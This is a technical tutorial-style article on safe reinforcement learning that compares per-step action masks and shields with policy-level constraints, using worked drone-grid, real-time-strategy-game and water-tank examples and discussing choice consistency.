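# Per-step action masks and safety shields compared with policy-level constraints in reinforcement learning

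## Filtering each action or constraining the whole policy: the two formulations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. When the agent controls a drone or a self-driving car, a mistake can cause a crash. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore look for ways to prevent or limit bad outcomes while the agent learns and once it is in use.

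One common approach uses a list or a monitor to remove the actions that count as unsafe at every step, and the agent earns as much reward as it can with the rest. Another common approach limits the agent's behaviour as a whole, for example to at most one crash in a hundred flights, without restricting individual actions. The agent then looks for the most rewarding behaviour within that limit. The two approaches often give the same result, but not always, and under either one the agent can make choices that look inconsistent with one another.

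### A drone on a grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) introduces the basic model with a delivery drone that flies over a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. A southwest wind sometimes pushes the drone diagonally. From cell 3A, the drone reaches 3B with probability p if it flies north, and 4A with probability p if it flies east. Either way, it ends up in 4B with probability 1 − p. Buildings stand in 5A and 5B, and the drone crashes if it enters either cell.

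So that the results can be checked by hand, we also assume that p is 0.9, the drone starts in 3A, and the flight ends when it crashes or reaches row B. A delivery in 4B earns 10, a delivery in 3B earns 4, and a crash earns nothing. For now, the drone can only fly north or east. From 4A, flying north reaches 4B with probability 0.9 and hits the building in 5B with probability 0.1. Flying east from 4A hits a building regardless of the wind.

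This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent chooses actions step by step. It consists of states (here, the cells), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, for each state or history. A history is the record of the run so far.

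The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ = 0.9, a delivery worth 10 on the second move counts as 9 at the start. The drone example does without discounting (γ = 1). The agent's ordinary aim is the highest expected return, and three policies are enough to show what is at stake:

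| Policy | Expected return | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 | 0 |
| East, then north from 4A | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| East, then east from 4A | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 |

With no safety rule at all, the agent flies east and then north, and crashes in nine flights out of a hundred.

### Filtering the actions

A stepwise filter is a function that assigns a set of allowed actions to each state or history. The agent maximises its expected return among the policies that choose only allowed actions. The simplest filter is an action mask, which lists the actions the agent may choose in the current state and gives all others probability zero. Some masks need no calculation. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) mentions a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface.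 That rule depends only on the present state.

A shield blocks or replaces actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. Control engineers use the name safety filter, usually for systems with continuous states and actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the allowed actions using the maximal safe set, which contains all the states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. An action is safe in a given state if every state it can lead to lies in that set.

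On the grid, this definition forbids more than the moves that can immediately hit a building. Both actions in 4A can end in a crash, so 4A is outside the maximal safe set. Flying east from 3A never hits anything itself, but it can lead to 4A, so the shield blocks that move too. That leaves only north, which has a return of 4.6. Designers find the safe set by working backwards from the failures, which can be done quickly by hand for a grid this small.

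A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. With what Könighofer and colleagues call a pre-shield, the agent receives a list of safe actions and picks one. With a post-shield, the agent picks freely, and the shield replaces an unsafe pick with a safe action. A pre-shield is easy to add to several standard learning algorithms because they have masked versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but it can disturb the learning. If the agent chooses east but the shield sends the drone north, the reward results from flying north, and an algorithm that credits it to east will misjudge east.

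Oh and colleagues define a post-shield as a function φ that takes a state s and a proposed action a. Ideally, φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe. They treat the filter as part of the environment, which makes the agent's world "bubble-wrapped". If the filter replaces "east" with "north" in cell 3A, then choosing "east" there has the effects and reward of "north".

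Whether a shield acts before or after the agent chooses makes fairly little difference to the behaviour it permits. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each kind of shield into the other. Here a choice is a probability distribution over actions, and a post-shield is a function from a history and a proposed choice to the choice that the agent carries out. The corresponding pre-shield lists exactly the choices that the post-shield leaves unchanged. To convert a pre-shield into a post-shield, a designer lets every listed choice through and restricts any other choice to the safest actions, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose an agent proposes north with probability 0.2, west with 0.3 and east with 0.5, and the choice is not on the list. If north and west are the safest actions, the agent goes north with probability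 0.4 and west with probability 0.6.

Because the list contains distributions and not just actions, a shield of this general kind can permit "east with probability at most one half", whereas an action mask can only include east or leave it out.

### Constraining the policy

A policy-level constraint is a limit on a quantity of the whole policy, such as its total probability of failure or its expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the expected-cost version as one of the most popular. The designer adds a cost function c, which, like the reward function, gives a number for each state and action. The agent then maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, measured from the start. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP.

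Expected cost and probability of failure can differ. Suppose the drone makes two moves, each with an independent 0.1 chance of scraping a wall, and can keep flying after a scrape. The expected number of scrapes is 0.2, while the probability of at least one scrape is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The expected count is never smaller than the probability, so a policy that keeps the count below a limit also keeps the probability below it. Researchers often use this fact because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, limits on the probability of ever failing are hard to handle directly. On the delivery grid, where a crash ends the flight, the two are equal.

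Written next to each other, the two problems have the same objective and differ only in the constraint. In the table, A(hₜ) is the set of allowed actions after the history hₜ, and δ and d are the limits on failure and on cost:

| | Stepwise filter | Policy-level constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise over policies π | E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] | E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] |
| Subject to | after every history hₜ, π gives positive probability only to actions in A(hₜ) | P(the run ever reaches a failure state) ≤ δ, or E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d |
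| Where the condition applies | at every step | once, from the start |

A limit on expected cost generally permits failures on individual runs, provided that they are rare or minor enough on average. Oh and colleagues object to this for systems in which a single failure is catastrophic. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which is known as zero tolerance, and describe their problem as the extreme case of a constrained MDP, where the cost limit is zero. On the grid, a limit of zero leaves the same policy as the shield does, which is to fly north.

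### One path and all the paths

A limit on failure probability is harder to enforce with a filter when it is above zero. A policy's failure probability is the total probability, under that policy, of all paths that end in failure, but a filter's input is only the path the agent has followed so far. Heck and colleagues identify this mismatch as the basic difficulty in building shields for probabilistic safety.

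With a limit of 0.095, a policy-level constraint allows the plan of flying east and then north, which has a crash probability of 0.09, and the agent gets 9.1. The same limit can be applied at each step using the rule that Könighofer and colleagues adopt for probabilistic shields. An action is safe under this rule if, after it, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most the limit. Flying east from 3A is allowed because the safest continuation has a crash probability of 0.09. If the wind then stays calm, the drone arrives in 4A, where north carries a risk of 0.1 and east a risk of 1, so neither action meets the limit.

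The outcome then depends on the fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists two kinds, a fixed emergency action such as landing and permission for the safest action only. If the fallback is the safest action, the drone flies north, just as it does under the policy-level constraint. If the fallback is an emergency landing that earns nothing, flying east is worth only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so an agent that learns with this shield in place will fly north from the beginning and settle for 4.6. The two formulations use the same model and the same number, but their results can differ because the wind carries the drone straight from 3A to 4B in one flight in ten. That possibility lowers the average risk at the start, but it doesn't help a drone that is already in 4A.

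With a tighter limit of 0.045, the agent under a policy-level constraint can toss a coin in 3A, flying east on heads and north on tails. Its expected return is then (9.1 + 4.6) / 2 = 6.85, with a crash probability of 0.045. No action mask can produce this result. If the mask allows east, the agent always takes it and crashes twice as often as the limit permits. If the mask blocks east, the expected return falls to 4.6. A shield that lists permitted distributions over actions can produce it by allowing east with probability up to one half.

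Heck and colleagues also prove that if a shield leaves two policies unchanged, it must also leave unchanged a third that copies one of them on one branch and the other on another branch, because on each branch the copy is indistinguishable to the shield from the original. A limit on total risk lacks this property. Two policies can each take all the permitted risk on a different branch, and a third that copies both risks exceeds the limit. This cannot happen when the limit is zero, because neither original takes any risk.

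### Consistent choices, and what counts as a menu

An agent's choices can be judged for consistency as well as safety. The economist Amartya Sen gave the name property alpha to one consistency condition, also called contraction consistency. It requires that if x is chosen from a menu S, then x is also chosen from any smaller menu T made by removing other options from S.

Suppose the drone has three routes. The short one earns 9 with a crash risk of 0.09, the middle one earns 7 with a risk of 0.04, and the long one earns 3 with no risk. An agent that wants the highest reward at a risk of at most 0.05 picks the middle route, and it would still do so if the long route were closed. The same is true of any rule that removes options that fail a fixed test and ranks the rest by a fixed score, because removing an option that wasn't chosen doesn't change the other options' scores or test results.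 This reasoning fails if the test depends on which options are available, as when a shield compares each action with the safest one available. Closing the long route might then make the short one acceptable, and the agent would switch to it.

A shield that violates contraction consistency needs a reason, but its designer may have a good one. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. In Sen's example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would take that same apple if there were a second one. The guest violates contraction consistency without being foolish. Sen (1997) adds in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that a person who maximises may have preferences about the process of choosing as well as its outcome.

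A plan that is best at the start is time consistent if it remains best, by the same standard, at every later point it reaches. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) loosely describes this as never having to question later the strategies found at the first stage. Ordinary MDPs have this property. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) connects it with Bellman's principle, the central result of the theory, by which an optimal policy solves the problem at every state it can reach, not just the first. A limit on expected cost or failure probability can remove this property. The drone's plan, "east, then north", satisfies the limit of 0.095 in 3A, but the same limit applied afresh in 4A rules out every action. Chong and colleagues quote the optimisation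 theorist Alexander Shapiro, for whom time consistency means that decisions do not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible. The drone's plan does not meet this condition, because its justification in 4A depends on a gust of wind that did not come.

Whether an agent violates contraction consistency can also depend on whether "menu" means the actions available in one state or the whole plans open to the agent. Suppose the drone can also fly west and the tolerance is again zero. Flying west from 4A leads back to 3A with probability 0.9 and, if the wind pushes the drone north, to 3B with probability 0.1. Cell 4A is now safe because the drone can always retreat from it, so the shield does not block east from 3A. The best safe policy is to fly east, retreat west from 4A, and repeat until the wind carries the drone to a delivery point. If V is the expected return from 3A under this policy,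 then V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × V), which gives V = 1.36 / 0.19, or about 7.16, compared with 4.6 for flying north.

Now suppose the drone can no longer fly west. The shield blocks east from 3A again, and the agent flies north. If the options are the actions in 3A, this violates contraction consistency, because the agent chose east from north, east and west but rejects it when only north and east remain. There is no violation if the options are plans, because the plan the agent had chosen, "east, and back west if necessary", is no longer available.

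## Masking illegal moves in a real-time strategy game

The rules of a game already determine which moves are legal, so a designer doesn't have to calculate them, as was necessary for safe moves on the drone grid. This makes games the simplest setting for comparing a stepwise filter with a policy-level constraint. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied action masks in µRTS, a small research version of a real-time strategy game, in which players gather resources, build and fight without taking turns. Agents for such games usually choose from one fixed list of actions that covers every situation, so most of the actions are illegal at any given moment. For the commercial game Dota 2, the list has 1,837,080 entries.

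The µRTS agent controls a base and a worker on a square map and has 200 time steps to harvest resources. It earns a reward of 1 when the worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back to the base. For each action, the agent picks a unit by its location, a type of action, and details such as the direction. Usually only two locations hold a unit that the agent can command, so a location picked at random holds one with probability 2/16 = 0.125 on the smallest map (4 × 4) and 2/576, or about 0.0035, on the largest (24 × 24).

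### Masking one action out of four

The agent's neural network gives every action a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. An action with score lᵢ has probability exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ), where the sum covers all actions. In Huang and Ontañón's example, the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ all have a score of 1, so each has probability 0.25. If a₂ is illegal, the mask replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸. Then a₂ adds almost nothing to the sum, and the probabilities become about 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

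When the scores differ, the mask keeps the ratios between the legal actions' probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and a₂ is again illegal. Dividing the other three by their sum, 0.7, gives 0.571, 0.143 and 0.286. Action a₀ is still four times as likely as a₁ and twice as likely as a₃.

### Why the gradient remains valid

Huang and Ontañón train the agent with a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the scores so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. The adjustment is the gradient of the log of the chosen action's probability, multiplied by the return. With softmax, the gradient for the chosen action's score is one minus that action's probability, and the gradient for every other score is the negative of that action's probability. If the agent picks a₀ in the example with equal scores and the return is 1, the adjustment is (0.75, −0.25,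 −0.25, −0.25) without the mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with it. The entry for a₂ is zero because its original score no longer affects the policy.

Huang and Ontañón prove that policy gradient updates remain valid when a mask changes the policy's probabilities from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies these updates, requires the probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The parameters don't affect which actions are legal in a state, so differentiability holds even if the legal actions change abruptly from one state to the next. The gradient computed with the mask is therefore the true policy gradient of the masked policy.

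### Ignoring the mask in the update

A programmer can easily make the mistake of sampling actions from the masked probabilities but computing the update from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. Its effect is easiest to see when every action has a return of 1, because the agent then has nothing to learn and the average update should be zero:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (illegal) | a₃ |
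|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the mask | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability with the mask | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Average update, using the mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average update, ignoring the mask | +0.171 | +0.043 | −0.3 | +0.086 |

If the update ignores the mask, the score of a₀ rises most, only because a₀ was already the most likely action. With a return of −1, every score moves in the opposite direction, so the score of a₂ rises although the agent has never tried it. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) give the general formula in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Adding a constant c to every action's return shifts the scores on average by ηc(μ − π), where η is the step size, μ is the distribution actions are sampled from and π is the distribution used in the update. The shift is zero when μ and π are the same.

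In µRTS, the agent trained with naive masking still reached final returns of 38.5 or more on every map, and on the smallest map it learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But its policy changed much more between updates than with any other method, and on the 24 × 24 map it needed 49% of its training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for correct masking.

The same mistake can do more damage in the training of large language models. Their actions are tokens (words or parts of words), and developers often mask out the least likely ones when sampling text. To correct the mismatch, engineers at DeepSeek save the masks from sampling and apply them again in the update (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Wang and colleagues tested such a correction on a model with nine billion parameters. After ten updates that ignored the mask, its accuracy on mathematics problems kept out of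 training fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. With the mask in the update as well, it rose to 84.2%. Some of that gain may be recovery, because the model had already been through 20 steps of uncorrected training. In their survey of published training methods, 7 of the 55 with disclosed sampling procedures left this kind of mismatch uncorrected.

### Masks against penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the agent attempts an illegal move. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on four map sizes. They trained each agent for 500,000 time steps and averaged the results over four runs:

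| Map | Return with the mask | Training time to reach 40 with the mask | Best return with any penalty | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 8.67% | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 11.13% | 0.5 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 11.47% | 1 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 18.38% | 0.5 | 17.37 |

The penalty worked only on the smallest map. Agents with a mask found their first reward within 0.05% to 0.08% of the training time, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10 × 10 map, agents with a penalty of 1 took 3.43%, or about 17,000 steps. Huang and Ontañón report that agents with a mask needed roughly 12% of the training time to reach a return of 40 on all maps, but their figures more than double between the smallest map and the largest.

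The size of the penalty was also hard to choose. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agent stopped selecting invalid units but earned no reward. On the largest map, it selected an invalid unit in about 198 of its 200 steps when there was no penalty. The mask covered only the choice of units and attack targets, so the agent could still choose invalid parameters for an action, such as an impossible direction.

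Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give another reason why training without a mask goes badly. One of their test environments is Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where "descend" is legal only on a staircase. Elsewhere it does nothing, so training lowers its score. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the score also falls for staircases the agent has not yet reached. Without a mask, the probability of descending on a staircase dropped from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. A mask prevents this by keeping illegal actions out of the update.

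### Removing the mask after training

Because masking keeps illegal actions out of the update, the network also gets no direct training in avoiding them. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell on every map, though on the three larger maps it was still far above that of any agent trained with a penalty instead. On the 16 × 16 map, the agent selected an invalid unit about 165 times in a 200-step game.

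Zabounidis and colleagues found that their strongest network's return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when they removed the mask. To address this, they train the network to predict which actions are legal, alongside its main task, and use the predictions as a mask when the true one is unavailable. An agent trained this way earned 43.2 with predicted masks. In SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a widely available implementation of masking, masks are optional after training, according to its documentation, so a designer who relies on the mask to prevent illegal moves has to keep supplying it.

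### Why the filter and the constraint agree

A mask for illegal moves filters actions at each step, allowing exactly those that are legal in the current state. The corresponding policy-level constraint requires the probability of ever making an illegal move to be zero. Any policy that takes only actions the mask allows meets this constraint. Conversely, if a policy reaches some state with probability 0.2 and makes an illegal move there with probability 0.05, its total probability of making an illegal move is at least 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so it violates the constraint.

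The one exception is a policy that would move illegally only in situations it never reaches, which doesn't affect its behaviour. The mask and the constraint therefore permit the same behaviour, and the best return is the same under both because they share an objective. This is also true of a constrained MDP in which each illegal move has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is zero. If the limit were 0.01, the agent could make an average of one illegal move per hundred games, while the mask would still forbid them all.

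Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* about constraints that apply to every transition. If the agent can choose only among feasible actions, the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained MDP. They call an action feasible only if the agent can also avoid violations afterwards. This extra condition makes no difference for move legality as long as every state has at least one legal move.

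*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) enforces constraints by deleting forbidden actions from each state's list of available actions, which can leave the agent with no legal move in some states. When actions have predictable results, the method also deletes any action that leads to such a state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The mask then depends on later states as well as the current one. The harvesting game doesn't need this extra step as long as the agent has an idle unit to select, because doing nothing is one of the action types.

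### Consistent choices under the mask

A mask for illegal moves also preserves contraction consistency, because legality is a fixed test, like the risk limit for the drone's three routes. If the agent prefers harvesting to moving north, it still harvests when it can't move north for one step, since harvesting is still legal and just as valuable. Similarly, if the agent samples its actions at random according to their probabilities, removing one action leaves the ratios between the others' probabilities unchanged, as in the example with four actions, and makes none of them less likely.

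Removing an action from the whole game can change the value of another action. If the agent can't return resources to the base, harvesting earns 1 instead of 2, and the agent may prefer to do something else. As with the drone that could no longer fly west, this is not a violation if the options are whole plans. Removing the action doesn't change which of the remaining plans are legal, because a plan is legal whenever each of its moves is.

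### Supplying a shield as a mask

A learning algorithm that accepts masks can use them for safety as well as legality. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes a shield from a model of the environment and passes it to the learner as a mask. The paper's tests use MaskablePPO from SB3 Contrib as the learner. Before training, TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state. The mask follows the same threshold rule as the drone's probabilistic shield, with the safest action as the fallback, but in these tests the risk covers all future steps instead of a fixed number. Unlike a mask for illegal moves, this mask depends on what could happen later, but the learner handles both in the same way.

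Building the model usually takes specialist knowledge, so Pranger and Könighofer also created MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with automatically generated models. In the slippery-cliff world, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into lava. On slippery tiles it slides north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. If a single slide would carry the agent into the lava, the risk is at least 0.1, and both of the thresholds they tested, 0.01 and 0.001, block the move. If it would take two independent slides in a row, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which only the stricter threshold blocks. The stricter threshold therefore keeps the agent farther from the lava. On average over five runs, agents with either shield reached a high reward early and had few falls. Agents without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into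 the lava throughout training.

In the second test, an adversary patrols the grid. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it and loses 0.01 per step. The threshold is zero, and the shield allows for the worst the adversary could do, even though the adversary follows a fixed route. Agents with the shield quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Agents without it kept earning little and getting caught. Part of this gap comes from knowledge the unshielded agents lacked, because the shield is computed from a full model of the grid and the adversary. Needing such a model also limits the method in practice, since TempestPy has to list every state explicitly and can therefore handle only small state spaces.

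## A water-tank shield that looks ahead for safe continuations

A designer has to calculate safe actions from a model because, unlike the legal moves in a game, they aren't set by a rulebook. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and explained the calculation with the example of a hot-water tank.

The tank holds 100 litres, and a heater keeps the water warm. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so an agent learns by trial and error when to open and close the inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whatever the agent does. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

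### Turning the rule into a game

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The part about closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). This means that if the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A standard algorithm converts such a formula into a safety automaton, a machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state as soon as one breaks the rule. For the valve rule, the automaton must track the current setting and how recently it changed.

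Whether the tank is safe depends on more than the water level. At 99 litres, the agent can prevent an overflow if it is free to close the valve, but not if the valve has to stay open for another second. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but bound to hit the wall if it is going fast. Their shields store recent positions to enforce limits on speed and acceleration. Checking acceleration, for instance, takes three successive positions, so the shield stores the last two and checks every possible next one. They prove that storing fewer positions is not enough in general.

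A second automaton, called the abstraction, describes what the tank can do. Combining the two automata gives a game between the agent and its environment. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) write out the moves for the tank in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Each second, the agent opens or closes the valve. The environment then picks an inflow n, which is 1 or 2 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and an outflow m, which is 0 or 1. The level changes from s to s + n − m. In their simulation, every permitted pair of flows is equally likely, but the game does not use these probabilities. The agent wins only if it never breaks the rule, whatever the environment picks. The version by Alshiekh and colleagues has 602 states, after they merge all violations into one error state and all behaviour that contradicts the abstraction into another state.

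*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, by Alechina and Logan, describes how to solve such a game. The algorithm starts with all the states that don't violate the rule. In each round, it removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the game inside the remaining set. It stops when a round removes nothing, and the remaining states form the maximal safe set. In the paper's smallest example, the states are 0, 1 and 2, and only 2 is a failure. In state 1, the environment can respond to either of the agent's actions by moving to 2, so the first round removes state 1. In state 0, the agent can stay, so state 0 remains, and "stay" is the only action the shield allows there.

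### A ten-litre tank by hand

The tank calculation is short enough to do by hand if the tank holds 10 litres and the flows and valve rule stay the same. Suppose levels are whole numbers and 0 and 10 are failures, which leaves levels 1 to 9. The valve is either open or closed, and in each case it is free to change or must keep its setting for one or two more seconds. These six valve states and nine levels give 9 × 6 = 54 states. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed.

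The first round removes the states in which the system can fail in the next second whatever the agent does. If the valve has to stay open, these are levels 8 and 9, because the level can rise by 2 in a second and 10 is a failure. If the valve has to stay closed, only level 1 is removed. No states in which the agent is free to switch the valve are removed, because it can close the valve at level 9 and open it at level 1. The second round removes states that can lead to those removed in the first. For example, it removes level 6 when the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because the level can rise to 8 with one of those seconds left. A third round removes nothing.

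| Valve | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 2 more seconds | 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 1–5 |
| Open for 1 more second | 8, 9 | none | 1–7 |
| Open, free to close | none | none | 1–9 |
| Closed for 2 more seconds | 1 | 2 | 3–9 |
| Closed for 1 more second | 1 | none | 2–9 |
| Closed, free to open | none | none | 1–9 |

The maximal safe set therefore contains 45 of the 54 states. The shield allows an action if every state the action can lead to is in this set. The agent may open a closed valve at levels 1 to 3, because the level then rises to at most 5 in the first second, which is the highest safe level when the valve must stay open for two more seconds. It may close an open valve at levels 4 to 9. The shield for the full tank blocks opening above 93 litres, because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, and closing below 4 litres, because 4 − 3 × 1 = 1.

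The algorithm can also remove every state, in which case no shield exists. In a 7-litre tank, for example, three seconds with the valve open can add 6 litres, so opening it is unsafe even at level 1. But if the valve never opens, the tank can run dry. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a designer doesn't solve the game and instead uses a mask that blocks an action only if the very next state could break the rule. At 7 litres, this mask lets the agent open the valve, because the level can rise to at most 9. If it does reach 9, the agent has no safe action left. Keeping the valve open for another second could bring the level to 11, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so the mask blocks both actions.

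Looking further ahead lowers the highest level at which the mask allows opening:

| Seconds checked | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| More than 3 | 3 |

Checking more than three seconds ahead makes no difference, because the agent can close the valve by then. In other systems, the danger may be much further off. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another, because the second vat is out of range until the robot can no longer get off the belt.

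Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tested limited look-ahead on Atari games, whose inner workings are hidden in an emulator. Their shield simulates a fixed number of steps and picks the agent's highest-ranked action among those that begin a safe path. If it finds no safe path, it allows the agent's own choice. Every trained agent they tested broke 24 of their 43 safety rules. With a look-ahead of five steps, the two agents they shielded obeyed all the rules that depend only on the last ten frames, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. But one of them still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, as it had without the shield. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin, too early for a five-step look-ahead to prevent the miss.

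The computation needed grows quickly as the look-ahead gets longer. With the 18 actions of an Atari controller, there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, paths of five steps, and every further step multiplies the number by 18. Working backwards from the failures avoids this growth. According to Könighofer and colleagues, it takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph. But it requires a model of the whole game, which Giacobbe and Kroening didn't have.

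### The two guarantees at zero tolerance

A shield built from the maximal safe set makes every policy safe and leaves every policy that is already safe unchanged. Heck and colleagues call these properties strong safety and strong permissiveness, respectively. Alshiekh and colleagues proved both for zero tolerance, calling them correctness and minimal interference.

The proof of strong safety follows the run step by step. The run starts in the maximal safe set. Every state in the set has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to states in the set. The run therefore never leaves the set, which contains no failure states.

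The shield never interferes with a safe policy, because any policy that would take a blocked action has a nonzero probability of failure. A blocked action can lead to a state outside the set. From there, whatever the agent does, some sequence of possible events ends in failure, and since the sequence is finite, its probability is above zero. In the ten-litre tank, for instance, the shield blocks opening the valve at level 4. The tank overflows by the end of the three seconds only if the level rises by 2 each time, which has a probability of 0.25³, or 1/64, in the simulation by Waga and colleagues. If a policy reaches level 4 with the valve closed in one run out of ten and then opens it one time in a hundred, its probability of failure is at least 0.1 × 0.01 × 1/64, or about 0.000016.

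Like the faulty mask, this shield checks only the next state, but it checks whether that state is in the maximal safe set, not just whether it breaks the rule. The set was computed to account for everything that could happen later. At zero tolerance, the shield can also ignore other branches, since none of them may carry any risk. This no longer works once some risk is acceptable. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between zero and one, there are MDPs in which no shield has both properties.

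At zero tolerance, the shield and the policy-level constraint therefore permit the same behaviour, as the mask and the constraint did for illegal moves. Cano and colleagues define permissiveness by the runs a strategy permits. A strategy assigns a set of permitted actions to each history, and a winning strategy is maximally permissive if it permits every run that any other winning strategy permits.

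### Removing an escape route

Because the shield depends on how the agent can continue, a change in one state can make an action unsafe in another. Suppose water pressure jams the ten-litre tank's valve at level 9, so the agent can't close it there, and everything else stays the same.

The algorithm of Cano and colleagues keeps a list of states that have no safe action left. For each state on the list, it deletes every action that can lead there. If this leaves another state with no safe action, that state joins the list too. The process must end because the algorithm can delete each action in each state only once.

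In the tank, the first state on the list is level 9 with the valve open and free to close, because staying open can cause an overflow and closing is no longer possible. Level 7 with one more second to stay open joins the list because it can lead to level 9 (7 + 2 = 9), and level 5 with two more seconds to stay open joins because it can lead to level 7 (5 + 2 = 7). Opening the valve at level 3 can lead to this level 5 state, so the shield now blocks it. The agent may open the valve only at levels 1 and 2, and the maximal safe set shrinks from 45 states to 42.

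At level 3, the valve still works, and the agent has the same two actions with the same immediate effects. By contrast, when the drone lost the ability to fly west, it had one fewer action in its starting cell.

If the options are the actions at level 3, the agent now looks inconsistent. It used to choose "open" from a menu of "open" and "stay closed", and it now rejects "open" from the same menu. No rule based only on these two labels can give both answers. The picture changes if the options are whole plans. Suppose the agent is comparing three plans, with made-up values:

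| Plan at level 3 | Value | Before the jam | After the jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now, then close at the first safe chance | 10 | safe | unavailable |
| Open now and never close | 12 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Wait until level 2 to open, then close at the first safe chance | 6 | safe | safe |

Before the jam, the agent chooses the plan worth 10. The jam removes that plan from the menu because it requires closing the valve if the level reaches 9. The agent then chooses the plan worth 6, which never requires closing the valve at level 9. Contraction consistency allows this change because the plan the agent chose before is no longer available. If waiting had been worth 11, the agent would have chosen it both times.

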